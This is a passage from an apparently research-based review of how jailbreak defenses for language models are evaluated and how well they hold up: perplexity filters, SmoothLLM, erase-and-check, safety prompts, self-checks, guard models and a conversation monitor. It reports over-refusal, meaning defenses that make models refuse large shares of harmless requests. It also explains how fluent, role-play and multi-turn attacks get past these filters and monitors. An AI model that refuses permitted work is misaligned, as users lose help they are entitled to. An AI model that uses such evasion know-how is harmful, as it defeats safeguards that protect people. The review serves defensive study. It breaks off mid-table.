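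The difference arises largely because people labeled only answers that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded the obvious refusals that make up much of a normal test, and every harmless answer that remained was one the judge had wrongly flagged. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of the flagged answers (22%) harmful, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers. The study therefore shows that other judges are poor at catching the StrongREJECT judge's false alarms, not that judges guess at random on ordinary answers.

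False alarms add up when an attacker gets many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, the measured ASR after 50 attempts per request would be 64% for a model that never gave a harmful answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes one comparison in which an attack that tries many slightly altered prompts had the highest ASR before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterward. The correction multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, so it removes false alarms but doesn't add back harmful answers the judge missed.

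Checking only for refusal phrases is especially unreliable. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that repeated harmful requests without disguising them. The phrase check gave an attack success rate of 100%, a rubric applied by Qwen3 gave 50%, and an informal manual review gave 42%. Changing the evaluation procedure also moved one family of attacks from the top of the study's ranking to the bottom.

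Automated judges can also understate attack success. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, one author labeled 618 mostly difficult answers without seeing the judge's verdicts or which safeguard was in use. The author rated 494 of them harmful, while the judge rated only 402 harmful. These are one person's labels on a deliberately hard sample, but they show that researchers can't lower every automated ASR by a standard amount. They have to check the judge on answers from their own experiment.

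### The case against many comparisons

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates are invalid. For a comparison to be meaningful, they say, both rates should estimate quantities worth comparing, and each should be a valid measurement.

Their main example is a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which reported that an attack called Generation Exploitation succeeded 89% of the time on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation produced 392 answers to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while GCG got only one answer per request. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts would succeed 98% of the time, so the two rates don't show which attack is better.

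Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2 7B harmful requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each and with high randomness. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues' study of 17 jailbreaks, which allowed about 50 attempts, had reported 88% for the most successful one on the same model. The studies didn't use identical judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the apparent strength of some attacks comes from repeated attempts.

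Test sets can include requests that don't clearly violate policy. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests in Chu and colleagues' category for political activities and judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. A defense that correctly let the two allowed requests through would score worse for doing so.

Judge errors can distort a comparison even when the judge is equally accurate on both sides. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $TPR$ the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and $FPR$ the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The expected ASR is then

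$$E(ASR) = TPR\cdot\alpha + FPR\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two systems both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless answers from the first system, which gives a measured ASR of 46%, but flags 90% and 30% from the second, which gives 60%. A defense could cause a similar shift by changing how the model's answers are written. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not include defended models, so it does not estimate how large that effect usually is.

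Beyer and colleagues criticize the whole testing process and measure several of its flaws. They ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with different but reasonable choices of chat template, token filter and numerical precision, and the ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. Without a system prompt, it was 47%. On Llama 2, mishandling a single invisible whitespace token lowered the ASR from 91% to 63%. They also compared the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges on 5.3 million answers from 25 models under 10 attacks. The judges' ASRs differed by up to 25 points for some attacks and up to 24 points for some models.

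In another case, the choice of judge determined whether a result was statistically significant. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024. Beyer and colleagues estimated from a published graph that the automated judge rated o1 safe on 274 of 313 harmful requests (88%) and Claude on 247 (79%), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.004). Human reviewers rated o1 safe on 92% and Claude on 90%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.38). Beyer and colleagues still accept OpenAI's overall conclusion because larger internal tests supported it.

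They also present the case for current practice. Small test sets are cheap and can be enough to detect a large effect. Automated judges are imperfect, but they are the only practical way to grade thousands of answers. Other areas of machine learning have made rapid progress with flawed measurements. The argument for small test sets works well for papers that claim near-total protection but poorly for those that claim to beat an older defense by a few points, since an effect that small can disappear with a different judge or sample.

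Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, are less optimistic about progress when measurement is flawed. They point to research on image classifiers, where later tests broke most proposed defenses, often with attacks that already existed when the defenses were published. Success was easier to measure there than it is for LLMs, because a classifier's label is either right or wrong.

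### Differences too large for noise

A judge that makes the same errors with and without a defense can't create a reduction. If $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are the true success rates without and with the defense, subtracting one expected ASR from the other gives a measured drop of

$$(TPR - FPR)(\alpha_0 - \alpha_1).$$

The first factor is never greater than 1, so constant judge errors usually make the drop look smaller in percentage points. A large false reduction would require judge errors that change with the defense, or two tests that use different attacks, budgets or models.

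SmoothLLM's reported drop on Vicuna, from 98% to below 1%, is far too large to be sampling error or ordinary variation between runs. Even if half of the undefended successes were false alarms, as in the test of repeated requests, the true success rate would still have fallen from about 49% to below 1%. Alotaibi and Ahmed similarly conclude that labeling errors can't explain a fall from 74% to 3% in their own results, but could matter for the smaller differences among most of their safeguards.

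A 30-point drop in attack success on 100 requests is too large to be sampling error, but if the two rates come from different papers, the difference could be due to their judges, implementations or attack budgets. The drop is much stronger evidence if one team measured both rates with the same attack and budget and had people check a sample of answers from each condition. Differences of less than about 10 points also require testing the same requests in both conditions and repeating the runs.

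Rankings of the best defenses are the least reliable. If one defense lets through 1 of 100 attacks and another lets through 3 of 100, the 95% intervals for their rates are 0.2% to 5.4% and 1.0% to 8.5%. These intervals overlap, so the second defense may well be the better one.

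## Do prompt filters, prompt perturbation and safety prompts work beyond their original tests?

Defenses that act on the prompt are the easiest to apply to a new model, since most don't need its weights or activations, but they are much harder to extend to a new kind of attack. Most were built to exploit two weaknesses of machine-optimized attack strings, which look like gibberish and stop working after a few typos. Jailbreaks written in ordinary sentences have neither weakness. Safety prompts don't depend on these weaknesses, but they work largely by making the model refuse more requests of every kind.

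### Perplexity filters

To compute a prompt's perplexity, a language model estimates the probability of each token given the tokens before it. For a prompt $x$ of $n$ tokens,

$$PPL(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right).$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. A perplexity filter works only if attacks are less predictable than ordinary text.

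In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) scored prompts with GPT-2 and found that nearly 90% of GCG's attack strings had a perplexity above 1,000. A perplexity threshold alone blocked too many harmless prompts, so they trained a small classifier on both perplexity and prompt length. They acknowledged that the method fails on jailbreaks written by people.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise reports that a perplexity filter for Gemini 1.5 worked extremely well against an automated attack that produces unreadable text and poorly against one that produces readable text. The attacks were prompt injections, but the same limit applies to jailbreaks because the filter measures only how predictable a text is. The report also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can have high perplexity and trigger false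 alarms.

A short attack string can also go undetected in a long, fluent prompt, because a plain perplexity filter averages over all tokens. A windowed filter averages over short stretches instead. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) found the windowed filter harder to evade, but still concluded that perplexity filtering alone is heavy-handed.

### SmoothLLM and the fragile suffix

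SmoothLLM relies on a different weakness of GCG, whose attack strings usually fail if a few characters change. It runs $N$ randomly altered copies of the prompt through the target model and returns a harmful answer only if more than half of the copies produce one.

Robey and colleagues derive a guarantee for attacks that consist of a request plus a suffix. They call a suffix $k$-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least $k$ of its characters change, and works otherwise. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a randomly altered copy contains at least $k$ such changes. The probability that the defense stops the attack is then

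$$DSP = \sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

The average attack prompt in the Llama 2 test had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If five changes are enough to break the attack, nearly every copy is harmless. The vote then makes the more likely outcome even more likely. With ten copies, the defense succeeds 99.4% of the time if $\alpha$ is 80%, but only 3.3% if $\alpha$ is 20%.

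If the user instead hides the request in a story about a chemist, there is no separate suffix to damage, and the story still makes sense with typos in a tenth of its letters. In the formula, $k$ is larger than the number of characters that SmoothLLM changes, so $\alpha$ is zero and the guarantee offers no protection. The model may still refuse, but that would be due to its own training.

Robey and colleagues' original paper already showed weaker results for SmoothLLM against PAIR, a fluent attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request until the target answers it. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's attack success rate (ASR) on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29.

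The result on GPT-3.5 did not hold up in a later comparison. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) found in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* that SmoothLLM lowered PAIR's ASR on GPT-3.5 Turbo only from 92% to about 60%. Robey also co-wrote this paper, so a misunderstanding of the method is unlikely to explain the difference. The two tests used different harmful requests, and a rate that depends so heavily on the sample of requests is a poor guide to performance elsewhere. The comparison confirmed both earlier findings on Vicuna, where SmoothLLM's character-swapping version cut GCG's ASR from 100% to 0% and PAIR's from 100% to 46%.

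It also found that character swapping cut Vicuna's accuracy at following detailed instructions from 47% to 19%, because the typos garble harmless prompts too.

### Erase-and-check and the removable suffix

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, a defense that removes the adversarial suffix instead of altering it. It runs a safety filter on the full prompt and on each version with the last 1 to $d$ tokens removed, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

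The guarantee follows directly. Suppose an attacker adds a 12-token suffix $s$ to a harmful request $P$, and $d$ is 20. One of the versions that the filter checks has exactly 12 tokens removed, which leaves $P$ itself. For harmful requests drawn from any distribution $H$, the detection rate therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim H}[EC(P+s)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{P\sim H}[F(P)] \quad \text{for all } |s|\le d,$$

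where $EC$ and $F$ equal 1 if erase-and-check and the filter, respectively, flag the text.

The certified detection rate is the filter's accuracy on undisguised requests, so Kumar and colleagues could calculate it without running any attacks. On AdvBench, it was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small text classifier. But they trained DistilBERT on other AdvBench requests, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it would detect harms AdvBench leaves out.

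This guarantee also doesn't cover a disguise that runs through the whole prompt. If the user asks for a recipe in the voice of a fictional chemist, cutting words from the end shortens the story but never isolates the bare request. Kumar and colleagues extend the method to tokens inserted anywhere in the prompt, but checking every combination soon becomes slow. Their DistilBERT version took 28 seconds per prompt to allow for just six scattered tokens. That version still can't recover a request that the attacker has rewritten from scratch.

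The filter may still detect some fluent jailbreaks. In Ji and colleagues' comparison, erase-and-check cut the ASR on Vicuna from 100% to 10% for PAIR and from 100% to 2% for AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to refine handwritten jailbreaks. No other defense they tested did as well against both attacks.

But the filter also blocked many harmless prompts. Vicuna's instruction-following accuracy fell from 47% to 23%, which Ji and colleagues attribute to false alarms. With $d$ set to 20, the filter has 21 chances to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 2% of texts and its errors were independent, it would block about 35% of harmless prompts. Kumar and colleagues had measured an error rate of only about 3% with Llama 2, on harmless prompts that ChatGPT wrote. In this comparison, the filter's protection extended beyond its guarantee, but its false-alarm rate did not stay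 low.

### Rewriting the prompt without changing its meaning

Ji and colleagues designed semantic smoothing to keep SmoothLLM's vote but avoid its typos. A language model rewrites each copy of the prompt in one of seven ways, such as correcting its spelling, summarizing it or translating it. The defense relies on the rewriting to remove a jailbreak's disguise but keep the request. For example, a summary might drop the fictional setting and leave a plain request that the target model refuses.

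A small trained policy network chooses the rewrites. It learned to summarize or reformat suspicious prompts and to make only light edits to harmless ones. With this policy, the defense lowered PAIR's ASR on Vicuna from 100% to 20% and AutoDAN's from 100% to 26%, while instruction-following accuracy fell only from 47% to 44%. Choosing rewrites at random lowered the ASR for both attacks only to 44%. The policy's training data included PAIR and GCG prompts but not AutoDAN prompts, so the AutoDAN result is the better evidence of transfer to new attacks.

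Self-denoising also uses a vote, but it hides random words and asks the model to fill in the gaps. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) introduced it for text classification, where an attacker changes a few words to make a model misjudge a text. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024) reported that under one such attack, self-denoising was 13 percentage points more accurate than the next-best method at judging the sentiment of movie reviews and 20 points more accurate at sorting news stories by topic. In the same paper's jailbreak tests, it protected better than no defense, but its mathematical guarantee covers only classification.

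As a jailbreak defense, self-denoising relies on the model to replace a strange attack string with ordinary text. This makes sense for GCG. But if the defense hides 30% of the words in a role-play jailbreak, the most natural way to fill them in is to restore the role-play.

### Six newer models and 100 public jailbreaks

*Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit from August 2026, is the broadest test of these defenses on fluent attacks. The auditors collected 100 jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, such as Reddit, GitHub and academic papers, and tested them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They used Llama Guard 3 as the judge and had people check a sample of its verdicts. Before looking at the results, they wrote down how each defense should fail if the attacks violated the assumption behind it.

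| Attack success rate (%) | No defense | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-denoising | Semantic smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 |
| Phi-4 14B | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
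| Mean | 13.3 | 15.2 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 16.0 | 11.5 |

The mean ASR was 13.3% without a defense and between 10.7% and 16.0% with one. The test could show even less than these averages suggest, because four of the six models refused all 100 jailbreaks without a defense, so no defense could lower their ASR. Public jailbreaks are also the ones developers are most likely to have trained their models to refuse.

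Granite and Phi-4 are therefore the only two models on which a defense could have helped. Their average ASR was 40% without a defense. It was 31.5% with erase-and-check and with the perplexity filter, 32% with self-denoising, 43.5% with SmoothLLM and 47.3% with semantic smoothing. No defense had a lower average than the perplexity filter, even though the filter flagged no prompts at any of five thresholds.

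The auditors didn't adapt their attacks to the defenses. An attacker who did could have succeeded more often, which strengthens the evidence that the defenses failed. But semantic smoothing may have been at a disadvantage. The audit's configuration lists seven rewritten copies but no trained policy, and Ji and colleagues found that the policy made a large difference.

The audit's version of erase-and-check may also work differently from the original. The original is meant to block a prompt if the filter flags any version of it, but the audit counts 91 successful jailbreaks among records in which every erased version was labeled unsafe. If the filter assigned that label, the original would have blocked all 91, and the average ASR would have been about 8% instead of 13%.

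### Did SmoothLLM make Phi-4 less safe?

Phi-4's ASR was 24% without a defense and 38% with SmoothLLM. The auditors describe the increase as harm caused by the defense and report that it is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03). They suggest that the typos SmoothLLM adds disrupt the patterns that normally lead the model to refuse.

Some of the table's other results may not reflect the defenses' effects. As published, erase-and-check and perplexity filters can block a prompt but don't change what the target model reads, so they can't make it answer a jailbreak that it would otherwise refuse. Yet DeepSeek-R1's ASR was 0% without a defense and 11% with erase-and-check, a gap that sampling error would rarely produce (p < 0.001). Unless the auditors' version alters prompts, something other than the defense must have changed between the two tests, such as randomness in the model's answers or the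 judge's verdicts. The audit lists 11 results in which a defense backfired, and five of them involve these two methods.

The perplexity filter shows the noise most clearly. It flagged nothing, so its column should amount to a second test of the undefended models. The counts fit this reading. With 500 records per model, the percentages in that column correspond to 25, 6, 55 and 260 jailbreaks, which add up to the 346 that the audit reports for the filter. DeepSeek-R1's six jailbreaks can't be divided evenly among five thresholds, so the answers or verdicts must have varied between thresholds. The audit also mentions 803 records that a "token-ratio heuristic" filtered. If the heuristic blocked those prompts, the column isn't a pure rerun, though blocking couldn't explain why Gemma 4's ASR rose from 0% to 5%.

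If the column is a rerun, Phi-4's undefended ASR was 24% the first time and 11% the second. If the runs are treated as two tests of 100 prompts each, the difference has a p-value of about 0.02, so the auditors would count it as a significant improvement even though the filter did nothing. The table also contains 30 comparisons with the undefended models, so one or two would be expected to have p-values below 0.05 by chance even if no defense had any effect.

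Despite the noise, SmoothLLM may still have made Phi-4 more vulnerable. If Phi-4's true undefended rate is closer to 11% than to 24%, the gap to 38% is larger than the auditors thought. The three defenses that alter the prompt and take a vote also all had higher rates on Phi-4 (32% to 38%) than the three conditions that should leave the prompt alone (11% to 24%), though Granite shows no such pattern. Establishing that SmoothLLM harms Phi-4 would take repeated runs with and without it on the same prompts. If the auditors' explanation is right, more typos should also raise the ASR further, but they did not test this.

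The audit is stronger evidence that SmoothLLM's near-total protection against GCG doesn't extend to fluent attacks. On Granite, the attack success rate was 49% with SmoothLLM and 56% without a defense. Allowing only for sampling error, the 95% interval for the change runs from a drop of 21 percentage points to a rise of 7. This interval is consistent with a modest benefit, but not with a drop in the success rate to near zero.

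Self-denoising is harder to assess. It cut Granite's ASR from 56% to 28%, the largest drop in the table, but Phi-4's ASR rose by 12 points, and 43 of the 600 conversations ended in technical errors. The drop needs to be replicated because it appeared in only one of the two models and the test had so much unexplained variation.

### Watching a whole conversation

The audit also tested a defense against attackers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. After every turn, a monitor reads the conversation so far and can stop it. The original paper, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, reported a 93% success rate on its own benchmark.

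The auditors implemented the monitor with a running total. At turn $i$, a scorer gives the conversation an evidence score $\ell_i$, which is positive if the turn looks more like part of an attack and negative if it looks harmless. The total is

$$G_i = \max(0,\, G_{i-1}+\ell_i),$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when $G_i$ reaches a threshold. This rule detects attacks quickly if their scores are positive on average. If each question looks harmless by itself, the total keeps returning to zero.

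Of 6,000 four-turn attacks, 2,526 (42%) produced a jailbreak, and the monitor flagged only 306 of those (12%). DeepSeek-R1 had refused all 100 single-turn jailbreaks, but 76% of the four-turn attacks succeeded against it, so the single-turn result was not evidence of general robustness.

It is less clear how badly the monitor itself failed. The auditors chose to use a running total because the original paper doesn't specify how to combine evidence across turns. Half of the conversations used a keyword scorer and half used a language model, but the audit reports only combined results, so poor results from the keyword scorer could be hiding better ones from the language model. The auditors also didn't test the same conversations without the monitor, so its effect on the ASR is unknown.

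The audit reports a false-alarm rate of 15%, higher than the detection rate. But these false alarms occurred during attacks that did not produce a jailbreak. An alarm during a failed attack still correctly detects an attack, so the 15% doesn't measure how often the monitor would interrupt harmless conversations.

### Whether safety prompts recognize harm

Fluent language is not a problem for safety prompts, since they rely on the target model to understand the request. They might help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or they might simply make it more likely to refuse.

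Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, tested these explanations on eight open models with 7 billion parameters. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate 100 pairs of questions that share a verb, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. They recorded each model's activations just before it answered each question, with and without a safety prompt, and projected them onto two dimensions.

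Even without a safety prompt, harmful and harmless questions formed largely separate groups in the models' internal representations. Adding a safety prompt moved both groups in similar directions, toward the region where the model tends to refuse, but did not noticeably separate them further. The models could already mostly distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones, but sometimes failed to refuse the harmful ones.

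Their answers showed the same pattern. Averaged over the eight models, Llama 2's official safety prompt cut the share of harmful questions answered from 37% to 5% and raised refusals of harmless questions from 1% to 8%. Because the two groups of questions are already well separated, a general push toward refusal can prevent many harmful answers while adding few refusals of harmless questions. With the prompt, Mistral v0.2 went from answering 27% of harmful questions to 0%, while its refusals of harmless ones rose only from 0% to 2%. Llama 2 already refused every harmful question without the prompt, so adding it only raised refusals of harmless ones, from 4% to 21%.

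The wording matters too, more for some models than others. On an older version of Mistral (v0.1), Llama 2's full safety prompt cut the share of harmful questions answered from 65% to 20%, while a shortened prompt cut it only to 55%. On the newer version, both prompts worked well. None of the questions used jailbreaks, so the results show how safety prompts affect refusals but not how well they resist attacks.

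Researchers can optimize a safety prompt to treat harmful and harmless requests differently instead of pushing both toward refusal. Zheng and colleagues replaced the prompt's words with trainable numbers, and trained them to move harmful requests toward refusal and harmless ones away from it. This cut the share of AdvBench requests answered from 10.3% with the ordinary Llama 2 prompt to 1.4%. The training requires access to the model's internals, so the method is less portable than an ordinary safety prompt.

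Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, found similar effects in LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads images as well as text. They asked the model whether it would refuse each request and recorded the probability it assigned to refusing. Safety reminders raised that probability for harmful and harmless requests alike. Rewriting the requests separated harmful from harmless ones better, while random noise like SmoothLLM's had little effect.

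That better separation didn't reliably produce safer answers. When Long and colleagues had the larger LLaVA model first analyze the intention behind each request, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 30% to 26% on one benchmark and barely changed on another. Showing it examples of refusals raised that rate from 30% to 52% on the first benchmark, but the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 96% to 92%.

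### One refusal example on 82 models

*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, May 2026), the largest transfer experiment so far, also uses an example of a refusal as the defense. For each of 23 development models, the researchers picked the best of 220 examples of a refused attack to place before the user's prompt. They then tested the chosen examples on other models in a collection of 82, which came from 24 providers and ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

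To predict which example would suit a new model, they compared how the models answered the same prompts. They converted the answers into vectors and measured the distance between each pair of models. A new model received the example chosen for the closest development model.

The examples transferred to other models, and they worked slightly better when they came from a model that behaved like the target than from one by the same provider. On 30 target models, an example from the model most similar in behavior lowered the ASR by 33 percentage points, compared with 29 points for an example from a model by the same provider. The judge for these figures counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a jailbreak. With a language model as the judge, the reductions were 22 and 21 points.

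Most of the protection that carried over to the target models came from showing them any refusal at all, rather than from selecting the examples carefully. Under the refusal-phrase judge, randomly chosen examples did about as well as examples optimized on a random development model or on one from the same provider as the target. Under the other judge, examples optimized on a random model did modestly better than randomly chosen ones. One of the 220 examples was the best choice for about 40% of the target models, which also suggests that there was little to gain from tailoring the example to each model.

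That effect comes with more refusals of harmless requests. On 100 harmless requests, the share that the development models answered fell from 73% to 41% with their own optimized examples, or from 68% to 47% according to the language-model judge. For the 11 models in a direct comparison, harmful and harmless answers fell by about the same amount. Moving the examples to other models didn't solve the problem, since false refusals were about as common however the researchers chose the example.

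The same defense can reduce answer quality much more on one model than on another. Ji and colleagues also tested a defense that shows the model examples of refusals. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, it cut PAIR's ASR from 92% to 30%, while the share of answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred to an older model's fell only from 93% to 91%. On Llama 2 7B, it cut PAIR's ASR from 86% to 2%, but the share of preferred answers fell from 90% to 16%.

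## Do self-checks and guard models catch attacks they were not tested on?

Self-checks and guard models classify text by its meaning, so fluent jailbreaks don't automatically get past them the way they get past a perplexity filter. Some of these defenses catch most attacks in tests their designers did not run. But the same defense can catch nearly everything in one test and very little in another, and the strictest defenses refuse many harmless requests.

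### How the checks reach a verdict

A self-check can run before or after the target model answers. In SelfDefend, a second copy of a language model checks the prompt while the target model works on its answer. One version looks for a harmful part of the prompt, and another summarizes what the user wants and judges whether that is harmful. Intention Analysis has the target model work out the user's intention before responding. Self-Exam prompts the model to judge whether its answer is harmful after writing it.

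Developers train a guard model on prompts and answers labeled safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard started as a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B, while its Prompt Guard is a small classifier with 86 million parameters. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a guard trained on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and harmless ones from OR-Bench, both public collections. If a guard gives the labels "unsafe" and "safe" the scores $z_u$ and $z_s$, its estimated probability that a text is unsafe is

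$$p = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u}+e^{z_s}}.$$

The guard blocks the text if $p$ is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless text, so two guards that are equally good at telling attacks from harmless text can have very different detection rates if their thresholds differ. Testers often keep each guard's default threshold. *SafeDream* (2026), for example, applies the default to every turn of a conversation and records the first turn that the guard flags. A guard that wrongly flags 5% of harmless turns would flag about 40% of harmless ten-turn conversations if its errors were independent.

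A check may also miss the same attacks that the target model fails to refuse. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 attacks, and a check misses 10 of the 100. About two attacks get past both if the two fail independently, but ten do if the check misses only attacks that the model answers. This overlap is most likely when a model judges itself, since its safety training has the same gaps in both roles. A separate guard can have some of the same gaps if its developers used similar training examples.

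### Self-checks on other models

The 2023 paper that introduced Self-Exam claims in its subtitle that "By self examination, LLMs know they are being tricked". *When LLM Defenses Backfire* tested the method on six open models from 2024 with about 4 to 16 billion parameters, using harmful requests without a jailbreak. On average, Self-Exam lowered the share of harmful requests the models answered by 1.7 percentage points, from 18.5% to 16.8%, and raised their full refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous by 8.3 points, from 4.5% to 12.8%.

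The models could recognize at least some of these requests, even though this looks like a shared blind spot. With SelfDefend, they answered only 2.3% of them. But SelfDefend also made them refuse many more harmless requests, including 43% of the harmless questions that sound dangerous and 27% of everyday requests, compared with 2% of everyday requests without a defense. On Mistral 7B, it refused 68% of everyday requests, and accuracy on math word problems fell from 55% to 1%. On Llama 3.1 8B, it refused only 4% of everyday requests, and math accuracy didn't change. Much of SelfDefend's protection on the weaker performers came from refusing more of everything, as with the safety prompts discussed earlier.

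Intention Analysis has the most consistent record against jailbreaks. *SecurityLingua* (2025), which proposes a rival defense, found that Intention Analysis cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 35% to 4% over several models and attacks. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, found almost the same reduction on Llama 3.1 8B, from 34% to 4%, with nine attacks. Neither team had an obvious reason to overstate the method's effectiveness. However, as described earlier, analyzing the user's intention did not make LLaVA-1.5 refuse more harmful requests.

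Mia and colleagues also measured false refusals and response times on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-4B, a small 2026 model run with step-by-step reasoning. Their test included Self-Eval, which prompts a model to judge harmfulness, and PARDEN, which asks the model to repeat its own answer and treats failure to repeat it as a warning sign.

| Defense | ASR on Llama, nine jailbreaks | False refusals, Llama | False refusals, Qwen | Response time, Llama | Response time, Qwen |
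|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 8.0% | 2.4% | 14 s | 72 s |
| Self-Eval | 17.8% | 5.2% | 4.4% | 14 s | 73 s |
| PARDEN | 5.3% | 17.6% | 50.0% | 123 s | 92 s |
| Intention Analysis | 4.2% | 32.4% | 23.2% | 16 s | 165 s |
| Prompt Guard | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 14 s | 71 s |

Intention Analysis still protected the models in this test, but it refused about a third of the harmless questions on Llama and a quarter on Qwen. It also more than doubled Qwen's response time, though it barely slowed Llama. Self-Eval took little compute and caused few false refusals, but it stopped only about half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It cut the success rate from 40% to zero for requests written in cipher, but only from 40% to 38% for TAP, an attack that keeps rewriting a request in fluent language.

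PARDEN's results on Qwen, the reasoning model, are hard to believe. With PARDEN, the share of plain harmful requests that Qwen answered rose from 4% to 44%, and it refused half of the harmless questions. A defense that only blocks answers can't make a model more harmful. The implementation may have mishandled Qwen's reasoning text, or the judge may have misread the repeated answers, so the result is weak evidence about whether repetition is a good self-check for reasoning models. Self-Eval and Intention Analysis ran on Qwen without such problems, but Qwen answered so few plain harmful requests without a defense that they had little to catch.

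Prompt Guard's perfect score is no more useful, because it also blocked every harmless question. Its designers meant it to detect both jailbreaks and prompt injections, and Mia and colleagues may have counted its injection label as a reason to block ordinary user prompts. A bad mapping from labels to decisions can make a guard useless even when the classifier is unchanged. Comparisons of guards with different labels often need such a mapping. *UniGuard* (2026), for instance, maps every guard's labels to "safe" and "unsafe" before scoring them.

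Self-checks on an agent's answers can also miss unsafe plans. In another of Mia and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B ran as an agent that could plan and call tools. Self-Eval cut the ASR of three attacks to zero, measured by the final answer, but under one of those attacks, 94% of the agent's plans were still unsafe. The check also raised the time per task in that test from 122 to 503 seconds.

### Longer, more structured attacks

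Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, tested whether simple defenses can cope with long prompts that combine role-play, overridden instructions and several steps of reasoning. They ran 74 such prompts against five defenses on each of six open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The self-check had the lowest attack success rate on every model, letting through about 9.5% of attacks on Llama 3.2 1B. On Llama 3.2 3B, a keyword filter let through about 42% and a hardened system prompt 39%. The keyword filter also let through more than 30% on Gemma 3 1B.

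A keyword filter probably does badly here because a long prompt can spread a harmful request over a story without using any phrase on the filter's list. The self-check has the advantage of reading the model's answer.

In this "self-check", however, Jaiswal and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 check every answer instead of having each model check its own. They chose DeepSeek-R1 because it had resisted attacks well and reasons before answering. The result supports using a more robust model as an output guard, but it isn't evidence that Llama 3.2 1B could have caught its own harmful answers. Jaiswal and colleagues also warn that a model may rationalize its own unsafe output.

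The size of the reduction is also unknown. Jaiswal and colleagues tested the undefended models on a different, simpler set of 73 prompts, so they have no undefended rate for the long ones. DeepSeek-R1 1.5B and Qwen3 4B both had an ASR of 0% with the self-check, but they had hardly failed without it. On the simpler prompts, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B had given one harmful answer and Qwen3 4B had not completed any answers. The ranking of the five defenses is more reliable because they were all tested on the same 74 prompts, but it leaves out false refusals, which the study didn't measure.

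### Thirteen guardrails on nine attacks

Wang and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison of guard models and self-checks. They tested 13 configurations on two open models, Llama 3 8B (2024) and Vicuna 13B (2023). The nine attacks included handwritten jailbreaks collected online, machine-optimized prompts, harmful requests in Bengali and two multi-turn attacks. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. To measure false alarms, they used 805 everyday instructions and 1,000 harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful. They also recorded the added delay and memory use, and combined all these measures into one ranking.

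| Guardrail | What it reads | Mean ASR, Llama 3 8B | Mean ASR, Vicuna 13B | Overall rank of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
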